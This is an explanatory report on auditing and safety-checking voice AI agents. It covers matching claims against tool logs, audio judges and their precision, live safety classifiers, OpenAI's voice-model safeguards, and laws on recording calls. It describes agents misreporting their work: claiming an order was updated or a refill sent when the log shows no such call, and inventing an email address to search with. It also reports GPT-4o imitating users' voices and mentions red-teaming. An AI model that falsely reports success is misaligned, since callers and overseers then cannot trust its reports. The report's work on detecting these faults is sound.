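The procedure will flag true statements if the log omits calls made by a model the agent delegated the work to. A tool result of "queued" supports "I've sent your request" but not "your refill is ready". When an agent reports an outage and the log contains no error, a reviewer should check the service's own monitoring and the agent's instructions before calling the claim invented, because the developer may have told the agent about a real outage.

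Here is the procedure applied to Mei's call.

| What the agent told her | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It tried an email address and found no account | An email lookup that returned "User not found" | Supported |
| It found her account | A lookup by name and ZIP code that returned her identifier | Supported |
| Her profile address is now 445 Maple Drive | A successful change to her profile | Supported |
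| The address on her order has been updated | No call | **False success** |

The procedure catches the false claim about the order but misses two other faults. The first is in the top row, where the agent searched for pat.doe@example.com, an address it had made up, before Mei had given any email address. The agent reported the search accurately, so its claim matches the log. Finding this error requires comparing the tool's arguments with what the caller said.

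That comparison needs to allow for some spelling differences. When Artificial Analysis checks whether people in its arena followed their assigned task, it treats a mismatch in a name or address they never spelled out as a possible transcription error. Values they spelled out or corrected must match exactly, as must amounts and dates. The same rule would suit a business checking tool arguments against transcripts, which could use the recording to resolve important mismatches.

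The second fault is that the agent never exchanged the jigsaw. It offered to swap it for a 500-piece puzzle, and Mei said "Yes, please," but the agent went silent and she moved on to her address. The agent never said it had made the exchange, so there was no claim to match against its tool calls. To catch this kind of fault, someone would have to list what the caller asked for and look for requests with no corresponding action. The caller's transcript is the quickest way to make that list. In all, the agent made only one of the four changes the task required.

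### The pharmacy call again

In the invented pharmacy call, the agent told the caller the refill had been sent, but the log contains no refill request, so the procedure flags a false success. The wrong dose in the parallel transcript doesn't affect this check.

Using the transcript to fix the problem is dangerous, because a system that automatically filled in missing requests from it would order 50 mg tablets for someone who takes 15 mg. A flag shows that the refill never went out, but not what the correct request was, so the pharmacy should check the recording and the prescription, or phone the customer back.

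If the agent had told the caller that the refill system was down, but the log showed no request and no error, the procedure would flag an invented failure unless the pharmacy's monitoring showed a real outage. If the agent had read back "fifteen milligrams" and then sent a request for 50 mg, the fourth step would flag the mismatch. If it had said "fifty" and also requested 50 mg, the claim and the log would agree, and only a comparison with the caller's own words could reveal the error.

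### Judges that listen to the call

Matching claims to a log shows only whether the agent did what it said it did. A business also wants to know whether the agent did the right thing, which depends on what the caller asked for and what the rules allowed. In τ-Voice, the researchers know the correct final state of every database in advance. Nobody knows the correct state for a live call, so companies have started to use audio judges, models that grade a call from the audio recording.

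Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents*, published on November 18, 2026, reports the accuracy of a judge that the company offers to its customers. Microsoft had the judge, GPT-Realtime-1.5, decide whether the agent had completed the task in each of more than 1,000 τ-Voice calls, then compared its verdicts with the benchmark's own pass and fail labels. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had itself completed about half the tasks in clean audio.

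The judge was right 79.8% of the time when it had the recording, tool calls and tool results, and 79.5% when it also had a transcript. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passed calls and on failed calls, was 79.7% without the transcript and 79.0% with it.

The transcript made no useful difference to a judge that already had the recording and the tool records. Both settings included audio, so the study doesn't show how well a judge would do with only the transcript and the tool records. Many businesses would want that comparison, because text is cheaper to store and process than audio.

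Microsoft's other experiment comes closer but is also inconclusive. An audio judge and a text judge each rated customer satisfaction from 1 to 5. Their ratings matched on 37.4% of calls and were within one point on 84.0%. The judges used different models, and no customers had provided ratings, so there is no way to tell which judge was more accurate.

The 79.8% may also overstate how well the judge would do in practice. Before the test, Microsoft removed calls whose correct label couldn't be reliably determined from the evidence available to the judge, but a business will still receive such calls. On the other hand, Microsoft now suggests a newer judging model, GPT-Realtime-2.1, which might do better. It also offers an evaluator for groundedness, which seems more relevant to hallucinated outcomes, but didn't include it in these tests.

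### Why running the judge twice helps little

Microsoft ran the task-completion judge twice on the same calls, and the two runs agreed on 91.9% of verdicts (Cohen's kappa 0.84). This is good consistency, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct.

The published figures show how often that happened. The two runs were right 79.7% and 79.6% of the time. Whenever they disagreed, exactly one of them was right, because the only possible verdicts are pass and fail. The share of calls that both got right is therefore

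(79.7% + 79.6% − 8.1%) / 2 = 75.6%

That leaves 16.3% of calls that both runs got wrong, or about four fifths of each run's errors. If a business accepted a verdict only when two runs agreed, the accuracy of accepted verdicts would rise from just under 80% to about 82%. Most of the judge's mistakes are systematic, so a second run would not correct them. A tool log or a human reviewer is a more useful second opinion because it doesn't share the judge's systematic errors.

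### When most calls succeed

An accuracy of about 80% means something different on a phone line where few calls fail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calls fail, and the judge correctly identifies 79.7% of failures and 79.7% of successes. It catches about 80 of the failures. It also wrongly flags 20.3% of the 900 successful calls, which is 183 false alarms. The proportion of flagged calls that really failed, known as precision, is

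80 / (80 + 183) = 30%

Precision changes greatly with the failure rate, even though the judge stays the same.

| Failed calls per 1,000 | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 199 | 7% |
| 100 | 80 | 183 | 30% |
| 300 | 239 | 142 | 63% |

These calculations assume that the judge is equally good at recognising failures and successes. Microsoft published only the average of the two rates. If the judge caught 70% of failures and passed 89.4% of successful calls, the average would be the same, but precision with 100 failures would be 42%. If the two rates were swapped, it would be 25%. A business should therefore have people label a sample of its own calls and measure each rate separately.

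At 30% precision, the judge is still useful for deciding which calls to review. Staff would examine 263 calls instead of 1,000 and find four fifths of the failures. But if a flag automatically triggered a second attempt at the refund or booking, about seven in ten of those attempts would follow a call that had already succeeded. Checking the tool log first would prevent many of these duplicates. The 737 calls that the judge passed would contain about 20 failures, which staff could find only by reviewing some of those calls too.

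## Safety checks while the agent is speaking

If an audio judge finds after a call that the agent never issued a refund, staff can still issue it, but a caller who was given dangerous medical advice may already have followed it. Preventing that harm takes a check that runs during the call and can act within seconds. The check can listen to the audio or read a transcript. Using a transcript for this check gives companies a reason to transcribe calls even when the speech model doesn't need the text to reply.

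### How a live check works

A live check runs alongside the speech model in case the model's training to refuse harmful requests fails. It repeatedly samples the conversation, taking either a few seconds of audio or the latest words of a transcript. A classifier, a model that sorts its input into categories, then scores the sample for each kind of harm, such as threats or encouragement of self-harm. The system compares the scores with limits the developer has set.

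If the scores run from 0 to 1, a developer might let the reply continue below 0.5, steer it between 0.5 and 0.8, interrupt it between 0.8 and 0.95, and end the call above 0.95. Steering changes what the agent says next without stopping the conversation, for example by adding an instruction to mention a crisis line.

Lower limits catch more harm but also cut off more harmless conversations, and even rare mistakes add up at ChatGPT's scale. More than 150 million people use its voice and dictation features each week, according to OpenAI figures in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. If a check wrongly ended one in 10,000 harmless conversations, it would cut off about 10,000 out of every 100 million.

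The length of the sample matters too. "Double it" is harmless in a pizza order but may be dangerous in a conversation about sedatives, and a classifier that receives only the last two seconds can't distinguish the two. A longer sample provides the context, but if the developer waits for more speech to accumulate, the result comes later.

The system can check the caller's words as well as the agent's. If it flags the caller's request early enough, it can block the reply before it starts. A parallel transcript may come too late, or not at all, so the developer has to decide in advance whether the agent may answer without it.

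### How much the caller hears first

At 150 words a minute, an agent speaks 2.5 words a second. If a check lags the audio by one second, the caller hears the words that triggered it and two or three more before the system can cut the agent off.

Suppose a pharmacy's agent wrongly says, "If the pain gets worse, you can safely double the dose tonight." The sentence lasts 4.8 seconds and isn't clearly unsafe until the end of "dose", at 4.4 seconds. With a one-second lag, the safety check flags the sentence at 5.4 seconds, after the agent has finished saying it, so the system can only play a correction.

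A buffer solves this by holding back the agent's audio while the check runs. With a one-second buffer, "dose" finishes playing just as the verdict arrives, so the check blocks only "tonight". To keep the caller from hearing "double the dose", the buffer must last at least 2.2 seconds, which covers the 1.2 seconds those three words take and the check's one-second lag.

The table adds each buffer to 320 ms, GPT‑4o's average response time. That figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's safety tests and protections.

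| Buffer | What the caller hears | Wait before the reply starts |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole sentence | 0.32 s |
| 1 second | Everything except "tonight" | 1.32 s |
| 2.2 seconds | "If the pain gets worse, you can safely" | 2.52 s |

Even the one-second buffer makes the caller wait four times as long for a reply to start. The delay occurs only once per reply, since the audio then plays at normal speed. The delay is worse for a full-duplex agent, whose "mhmm" would arrive a second late, in the middle of whatever the caller said next.

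These calculations assume that the model generates speech no faster than the caller hears it, but many speech models are faster. At three times playback speed, the model would finish generating "dose" after about 1.5 seconds, and the verdict would arrive at about 2.5 seconds. The caller wouldn't hear "double" until 3.2 seconds, so the system could stop the sentence in time without a buffer. The caller would still hear an unsafe phrase in full only if it ended within the first 1.5 seconds of speech.

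A cascade has a similar advantage, because the developer can check each sentence of the reply before sending it to the synthesiser. The only added delay is the time the classifier takes to process each sentence. A full-duplex model that generates sound in step with the conversation doesn't give the developer time for this check. For live safety checks, a script written before the agent speaks is more useful than a transcript made alongside the audio.

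### The checks on GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI already had a moderation classifier for text, so it transcribed what the user and GPT-4o said in voice conversations and ran the classifier on the transcripts. For other risks, OpenAI built checks that run on the model's audio.

| What the check looked for | What it examined | What happened if it found it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful language | Transcripts of the user and the model | The system blocked the output in certain high-severity categories |
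| Requests for erotic or violent speech | Transcript of the user | The system blocked the output |
| A voice other than the chosen preset | Sound of the model's speech | The system blocked the output and ended the conversation |
| Music | The model's output, presumably its sound | The system blocked the output |

The third check dealt with a fault that a transcript can't show. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began to imitate the user's voice without being asked, though the words it spoke might have been entirely harmless. In one recording it shouts "No!" and carries on in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI linked some of these incidents to very short, often inaudible user messages, which tended to come from noisy places such as a car, or from a cough.

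A separate classifier compared the model's voice with the approved one as the model generated the audio. In OpenAI's tests, it caught every meaningful deviation in English and other languages. Its precision was 96% in English and 95% in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages. Those shares would probably be larger in real use, where the model rarely imitated another voice. OpenAI acknowledged that its system disconnected more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English.

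OpenAI also described gaps in the text checks. The filter for erotic and violent speech wasn't designed for sounds without words, such as screams or gunshots, although there was some evidence that GPT-4o tended to refuse requests for sound effects.

OpenAI's main test of harmful content relied on text in the same way. A synthesiser read existing written prompts aloud, GPT-4o answered in speech, and a classifier graded a transcript of the answer. The model scored 1.0 for avoiding unsafe replies in audio and 0.99 in text, which is good evidence that its training to refuse carried over to speech. But a refusal spoken in an imitation of the user's voice would have passed, so OpenAI tested the voice separately. The spoken prompts were also synthetic, and OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions, which are normal on a phone line, made the model's safety behaviour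 less reliable.

### What a text check misses

A caller who says "I'm fine" while crying produces the same transcript as one who is fine. The speech models that Bartelds and colleagues tested could usually identify such distress when asked, but they failed to act on it. This is a reason to try a separate audio check that asks a model throughout the call whether the caller sounds distressed. Noticing distress would then no longer depend on the agent that is busy with the caller's request.

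A transcript may also fail to show that the speaker is a child. A text check can detect a mention of school or a birthday, but a ten-year-old who asks for a frightening story may use the same words as an adult. Some harmful inputs also rely on sound rather than words, so a check of the transcript alone can't detect them.

Transcripts can also leave out other people in the room. The transcripts in Mangla's study omitted nearly all second voices, so a live check based on them would have classified a coached caller as speaking freely.

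Recognition errors can lead to wrong safety decisions. The check may score a sentence as the opposite of what the caller said because the recogniser dropped a "not", or end a call over a sentence the recogniser invented during silence. Both mistakes would be more common for callers whose accents the recogniser handles poorly.

An audio classifier can miss harms that its developer didn't train it to detect. The one that checked GPT-4o's voice would have passed an explanation of how to commit fraud if the model gave it in the approved voice. Text checks are better suited to that kind of harm, and they can reuse classifiers that companies have already built for written chat.

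### Why a decision based on sound is harder to explain

When a text check ends a call, a reviewer can read the triggering sentence in a few seconds. They can also search for other calls with similar wording, or change a word and rerun the classifier. None of this fully explains the classifier's decision, but two people can at least disagree about it while looking at the same text.

An audio check might report a distress score of 0.83 at two minutes and fourteen seconds. To interpret the score, the reviewer has to play that part of the call, and may hear someone who is upset or someone out of breath from climbing stairs. If the business didn't keep the recording, the reviewer can't check the score. A transcript could even make matters worse, because a reviewer who reads "I'm fine" beside a high distress score may conclude that the check was wrong and overturn a correct decision.

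Some audio checks are easier to review. The GPT-4o voice check compared the model's speech with a known voice, so a reviewer could play the two side by side. Checks for distress and age have no such reference recording. A classifier that estimates age will mistake some adults with high voices for children, and those adults will have no sentence in the transcript to point to when they complain.

Such a classifier, when it infers distress or youth, also makes the kind of judgement that OpenAI has tried to limit in its models. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence, religion or personality from their voice, and to hedge when asked about an accent. The live check may be done for a good reason, but the caller can't see the guess and so has less chance to correct it.

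### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-Live

GPT-Live makes these questions harder because it can speak at any moment and has no fixed turns after which to run a check. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published at the model's launch in July, the system checks both the user's input and the model's output during the conversation. When it detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. For conversations about biological and chemical threats, automated monitors can also end the call, and OpenAI may give worse service to people who repeatedly misuse the model.

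OpenAI aims for these protections to match those on its text models, with some additions for voice. It does not specify in the card whether the live checks use transcripts, audio or both. Transcripts probably have some role, because GPT-Live uses the same monitoring, review and enforcement systems as the text models, and Uberti and Malkani write that parts of OpenAI's safety systems still need separate messages from a user and an assistant. But we can infer little from this about the checks that can interrupt a sentence. The card also contains no figures for how quickly those checks act, how many harmful replies they miss or how often they stop a harmless conversation.

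Its figures measure the safety of the model's responses. One set of tests used real audio from users who had agreed to share their conversations, and another used prompts written by OpenAI and read by a speech synthesiser. The table compares GPT-Live-1, the version for paying users, with Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores mean safer responses, and the maximum is 1.00.

| Category | Advanced, real audio | GPT-Live-1, real audio | Advanced, synthetic audio | GPT-Live-1, synthetic audio |
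|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The gains on illicit behaviour and self-harm appear in both sets. But OpenAI built the real-audio tests around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally, and designed the synthetic ones to target its existing models' likely weak points. Testing on the old model's weak points favours the new model, so the improvement across all conversations is probably smaller. OpenAI warns that neither set measures how often the models respond safely in ordinary use.

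The most interesting row is emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on the AI for support. GPT-Live-1 did much better than its predecessor on synthetic audio and slightly worse on real audio, although OpenAI notes that the drop from 0.88 to 0.82 is not statistically significant. GPT-Live-1 mini, the version for free users, scored 0.78 on real audio, the same as the model it replaced. OpenAI attributes such differences to real conversations being more ambiguous, having longer histories and including persistent attempts to push the model towards unsafe replies. That seems right for emotional reliance, which may develop over weeks without any single alarming sentence. A live check that samples a few seconds at a time would be unlikely to detect it.

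It is also unclear whether the real-audio test measured how GPT-Live responds to users' voices or only to their words. OpenAI says its procedure was to "transcribe the audio, generate the model's response, and evaluate that response". If GPT-Live received the transcript, the test covers only the words. If it received the audio, and the transcript was only for grading, the test covers both. OpenAI does state that the synthetic test used speech as audio input, but a synthesiser may not sound convincingly distressed.

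OpenAI also had people try to make GPT-Live misbehave (red teaming), using child-coded voices, impersonation, scams and altered audio, among other things. After two further rounds of testing, OpenAI concluded that its fixes were robust, but it published no scores for these categories. The live checks were off throughout, so the exercise tested the model's training and can't show whether a check would recognise a child's voice.

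On October 15, OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-Live-1.1 in the voice feature for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers, and it opened the new version to developers on November 20, Beijing time, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026). OpenAI says the new version follows instructions better and is more reliable with letters and numbers. It has its own system card, listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, so the July scores do not necessarily describe the version that subscribers now use.

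### Checks that a developer can add

A business that builds an agent on GPT-Live can run its own safety check on the model's built-in transcript of the caller. That transcript was available in every run of a test by Parloa, a company that sells voice agents (*What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?*). GPT-Realtime offered no equivalent in Parloa's set-up.

Developers can also add a check when the voice model delegates work to a backend model. OpenAI relies on the backend model's own safeguards to cover the work that GPT-Live hands over. If the result comes back as text, a developer can check it before passing it to the voice model, and the caller is already expecting to wait. But the voice model then puts the answer into its own words, so a check on the text can't guarantee what the caller hears. If the backend returns "do not double the dose" and the agent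 drops the "not", only a check on the agent's speech could catch the error.

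## What the law requires to be recorded

None of the rules covered here requires a transcript of an ordinary call, though businesses often keep transcripts because they assume the law requires them. Some companies must keep a record, but it is usually a sound recording, a log of events, or copies of the messages they sent and received. Privacy laws also limit how much of a call a company may keep, and callers have sued AI vendors for recording or transcribing calls at all.

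The main duties to keep records concern high-risk AI systems in the EU and firms that deal in investments.

| Rule | What to keep | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Log of events | The system's provider and the business using it | At least 6 months |
| EU investment rules, calls about client orders | Sound recording | Investment firm | 5 years, or up to 7 if the regulator asks |
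| US securities rules, business communications | Originals received and copies sent | Broker-dealer | 3 years |
| US taping rule, for firms with many brokers from disciplined firms | Sound recording | Broker-dealer | 3 years |

### Event logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. The article mentions neither transcripts nor audio. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database.

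Developers of other systems must decide which events are relevant. Suppose an agent ranks emergency calls by urgency. A log containing only start and end times would not help find a call that the agent had ranked too low. The log would have to include the ranking, and a reviewer would need the caller's words, as sound or text, to judge whether the ranking was right. A transcript is one way to provide those words, but the Act doesn't require one.

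Technical standards may eventually be more specific. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, has come out since the EU amended the Act. The rest are still in development.

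The provider develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer uses it. Both must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that minimum. The provider's duty appears in *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and the deployer's in *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission. A business that builds on a hosted model may control only part of the log, so it should find out before launch what the model's host keeps.

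None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now start on December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. Voice agents change quickly. For example, OpenAI replaced the first GPT-Live model in ChatGPT's paid plans after about three months. Whether a new speech model counts as a significant design change will probably depend on what else changes with it.

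### Which voice agents are high-risk

Most voice agents that take bookings or answer questions about orders would not be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, give examples close to voice agents.

| Use | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Inferring a customer's emotions from their voice in a call centre | Yes |
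| Ranking emergency calls by urgency | Yes |
| Transcribing emergency calls and picking out keywords | Not as emergency-call classification |
| Scheduling medical appointments | Not as emergency-call classification |

The two emergency examples show that transcription alone does not make a system high-risk. A tool that transcribes a panicked caller's words and highlights keywords falls outside the emergency category because it doesn't evaluate the call. If the tool compares the transcript with past emergencies to help staff judge how serious the call is, it is high-risk, even though a person makes the final decision.

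The European Commission would assess an agent's components together if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone, so splitting the agent into parts wouldn't avoid the high-risk classification. A speech model that only chats with callers could be part of a high-risk system if it delegates to a text model that decides whether those callers qualify for public benefits.

Emotion recognition is the category most likely to cover ordinary customer service. The Act defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes a person's voice. This definition covers software that detects anger from a caller's tone, but not software that detects it from the words of a transcript. The draft's call-centre example covers systems that use tone, pitch and volume to decide when to transfer an angry caller to a person.

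Instructing an agent to transfer anyone who sounds angry could make it high-risk under the draft, but the leading speech models in Mangla's tests beat a cascade on emotional calls only when they had such a rule. A separate safety check that listens for distress could also make the agent high-risk.

Detecting a raised voice is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion, so the label "raised voice" might avoid the high-risk rules that "frustrated" would trigger. Pain and fatigue also fall outside emotion recognition because they count as physical states. The draft also excludes age estimation from the high-risk category for biometric sorting, because EU data protection law doesn't treat age as a sensitive characteristic. Its examples use faces and typing patterns, but the same reasoning should apply to checking whether a speaker sounds like a child.

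### Telling callers that they are talking to an AI

Since August 2, 2026, the Act has required providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people, whether or not it is high-risk, so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The only exceptions are for systems that are obviously AI and for some law-enforcement uses.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) recommend that phone calls start with a spoken statement such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone or the word "assistant" alone is not enough. Longer or riskier conversations may need reminders. An agent that phones a restaurant to make a booking must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

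Transcription tools fall outside this duty because they don't converse with anyone. The European Commission also excludes software that transcribes customer calls for behavioural analysis. A separate provision requires a business that uses emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, so the business may need to tell callers about the analysis of their tone as well as about the agent.

None of these provisions requires the business to keep a transcript of the disclosure. But if a caller later complains that the agent never identified itself, the business will want evidence that the caller heard the greeting, and the agent's text alone can't provide it.

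### Investment calls in the EU and the US

MiFID II, the EU's directive on investment services, requires firms to record phone conversations about client orders and trades on the firm's own account. This includes calls intended to lead to a transaction, even if none follows. Firms must tell clients about the recording in advance, and clients can ask for a copy.

The detailed rules under the directive require records to be kept in a durable format that allows replay and prevents anyone from altering or deleting the original. A transcript doesn't meet this requirement because it can't be replayed. The rules accept written notes for face-to-face meetings, which shows that legislators considered text and required audio for phone calls.

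A transcript may still help the firm comply, because the firm must periodically monitor its records, including the conversations. Searching text for mentions of a particular share is much faster than listening to every call. Parts of the directive refer to equipment used by employees and contractors, which doesn't obviously describe an AI agent. But the directive's basic duty concerns the conversation, so a firm that lets an agent take orders should not assume that the agent's calls are exempt.

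US rules are less demanding about phone calls. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) to keep the business communications they send and receive for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. It does not require broker-dealers in general to record calls, although specialised rules apply in areas such as security-based swaps.

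A separate rule requires a memorandum of each customer order, including its terms and the time the firm received it. A stored tool call could supply much of this information, once the firm has checked it against what the customer said.

FINRA, the industry's regulator, does require a small group of firms to record calls between their registered staff and customers. These firms have hired many brokers from companies expelled or otherwise disciplined for misconduct. An AI agent is not registered staff, so the rule's wording doesn't clearly cover calls that only an agent handled.

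### Privacy rules in the EU

The AI Act doesn't override the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, a company may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. A business that stores both the recording and the transcript of every conversation in case they prove useful has to justify keeping each one.

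Data minimisation seems to favour keeping the transcript and deleting the recording, because a recording can reveal an accent, an illness or another person in the room, details that a transcript mostly leaves out. But the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected, so a company may need to keep the recording for a while to settle disputes about the transcript.

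People can also request a copy of their data, which the company must normally provide within a month. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, considers a person's voice to be personal data in its own right. Its guidelines on access therefore say that a company may have to provide the audio of a recording, though a transcript can be enough in some cases, for example if the person agrees. A company that no longer has the recording only has to provide the transcript.

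### Health calls in the US

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. A clinic that uses an outside voice agent will usually need a contract that requires the vendor to protect that data. The clinic must generally use and share no more data than necessary, although this limit doesn't apply to treatment.

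HIPAA's security rules require systems that hold electronic health data to record activity for later examination. As in the AI Act, this means a log of events, such as who opened a patient's file. HIPAA's six-year retention period applies to documents such as policies and to records of certain actions the law requires. It does not generally require providers to keep recordings or transcripts of patients' calls for six years. State laws mostly determine how long providers keep medical records.

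Once a clinic uses a recording or transcript to make decisions about a patient, the patient can generally ask for a copy. Removing the patient's identity is easier from a transcript than from a recording. One of HIPAA's two de-identification methods requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and voiceprints. Software can delete a name from a transcript, but a recording with the name muted still contains the patient's voice.

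### Card security codes

A caller who pays by card may read out the three- or four-digit security code. The payment card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, prohibits merchants from storing this code after the bank has authorised the payment, even in encrypted form. Card companies and banks enforce the standard through their contracts with merchants; it is not a statute.

The standard's council has long applied the ban to searchable digital recordings. Speech recognition has made nearly all clear recordings searchable, so a business can no longer argue that a code is safe because it is stored only as audio.

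If a caller says the code aloud, it may be in the recording, the parallel transcript and the speech model's stored conversation. It may also be in the tool log, because the agent had to send it to the payment system. Deleting it from the transcript leaves the other copies in place.

The safer approach is to keep the code out of the conversation. Many call centres ask customers to type it on their phone's keypad, and equipment masks the tones before they reach the recording. A voice agent can hand over to the same equipment for the payment and resume the call afterwards. The tool log then only has to include the payment result and a reference number.

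### When the recording itself is the alleged violation

California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent before anyone records it. A separate provision covers calls involving mobile or cordless phones, even if the calls aren't confidential. A third covers outsiders who read or learn what people are saying while the call is in progress. People can sue for $5,000 per violation, so a business with thousands of callers could face millions of dollars in claims.

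The third provision creates a risk for AI vendors because a vendor may be an outsider to a call, even though the business it serves is a party. In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers who phoned companies including Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google's call-centre software listened to and transcribed their conversations without consent. Google argued that it was only supplying a tool to those companies. In February 2025, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Google could be an outsider if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, even if it hadn't done so.

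In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer phoned Domino's to order a pizza and gave her name, address and card details to what she alleged was an AI assistant run by ConverseNow. In August 2025, another judge of the same court let her wiretapping claim proceed, partly because ConverseNow allegedly used calls to improve its own products.

Both decisions came early in the cases, when judges assume the alleged facts are true, so neither established that the vendor broke the law. Other judges have been more sympathetic to vendors. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), which concerned software that recorded visits to a website, a judge dismissed the wiretapping claim because the vendor only stored the data for its client.

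Removing the transcript wouldn't necessarily protect a vendor from such claims. The wiretapping provision covers learning the contents of a call as well as recording it, and a speech-to-speech model has to process those contents to reply. Consent and the vendor's right to reuse the data matter more than whether the system produces text. EU law requires callers to be told that they are speaking to an AI, but they won't learn from this that an outside company will keep the call or train on it.

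Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting a voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify someone by their voice. An electronic signature has satisfied the release requirement since August 2024, but spoken consent at the start of a call does not. Companies must also publish a retention schedule and destroy voiceprints once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

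An ordinary recording is not a voiceprint, but software can make a voiceprint from it. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, a customer alleged that a drive-through voice assistant in Illinois had made one from his voice while taking his order, and a federal judge let part of the case proceed in 2022. In December 2025, a lawsuit against Fireflies.AI made a similar allegation about a meeting assistant that labels who said what.

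Speaker labels are useful in a transcript, but developers need to know how their recogniser produces them. If the system records the caller and the agent on separate channels, it can label both without analysing anyone's voice. Telling apart two people on the caller's end is harder, and the software may do it by measuring their voices. Whether those measurements count as voiceprints depends on the software and on how courts read the Act.

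### What makes a record auditable

A company can comply with every retention rule and still be unable to explain what happened on a call. An auditable record lets someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the call and check that the evidence is intact.

| What an auditor needs to establish | What the business should store |
|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | Numbered events, with entries for failed transcriptions and lost connections |
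| The order of events | Times from one clock for the audio, text and tool calls |
| The sound behind each line of text | The recording's identifier and the start and end of that passage |
| Which system handled the call | Versions of the speech model, recogniser, backend model and instructions |
| Nobody has changed the record | Protected originals and a history of access |
| What someone has removed | The type of information, the time and the reason |

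The business should store the speech model's version number, because a call from July and one from November may have used different models under the same product name. It should also store the recogniser's delay setting, because it affects the text.

The SEC's rules offer a useful model for protecting records against alteration. A broker-dealer can store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or it can keep an audit trail that records each change, with its time and author where applicable, and lets the firm recreate the original.

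A business can also use a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, to check whether a recording has changed. It calculates the hash when the call ends and stores it with the transcript, apart from the recording. An auditor can later recalculate the hash and compare the two codes. The recording has changed if they differ and is almost certainly unchanged if they match, but a match doesn't show that the transcript is accurate.

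The company also has to be able to find the record. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these policies cover the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A simple test is to choose an old call at random and ask someone outside the engineering team to produce the recording, transcript and tool log.

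### Search, redaction and deleted audio

Text is much easier to search than sound. Ten thousand five-minute calls contain about 833 hours of audio, which would take one person more than 100 eight-hour days to listen to. At 150 words a minute, the same calls produce 7.5 million words, which a computer can search in seconds.

Redaction, the removal of sensitive details, is also easier in text. Software can look for a 16-digit number or a name from the customer's account and replace it with a label. To remove the same number from a recording, the software usually has to transcribe the audio, find the number in the text, and use the timing of each word to mute the right passage. A company that keeps only audio may therefore need a temporary transcript to redact it.

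With this method, the recogniser's mistakes also affect the redaction of the recording. If the recogniser omits a card's security code, the code is missing from the transcript but remains in the recording. If it writes "for" instead of "four", a search for digits may miss the code and leave it in both the transcript and the recording. Even software that finds 99% of spoken codes would miss 100 in 10,000 payment calls, so a reviewer should also listen to a sample of redacted recordings.

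Redaction changes the file, so the redacted recording has a different hash from the original. If the business may lawfully keep the original, it can restrict access to it and give most staff the redacted version. If not, it should calculate a new hash after redaction and note which passages it muted. An auditor can then distinguish a removed card number from a gap someone made to hide a mistake.

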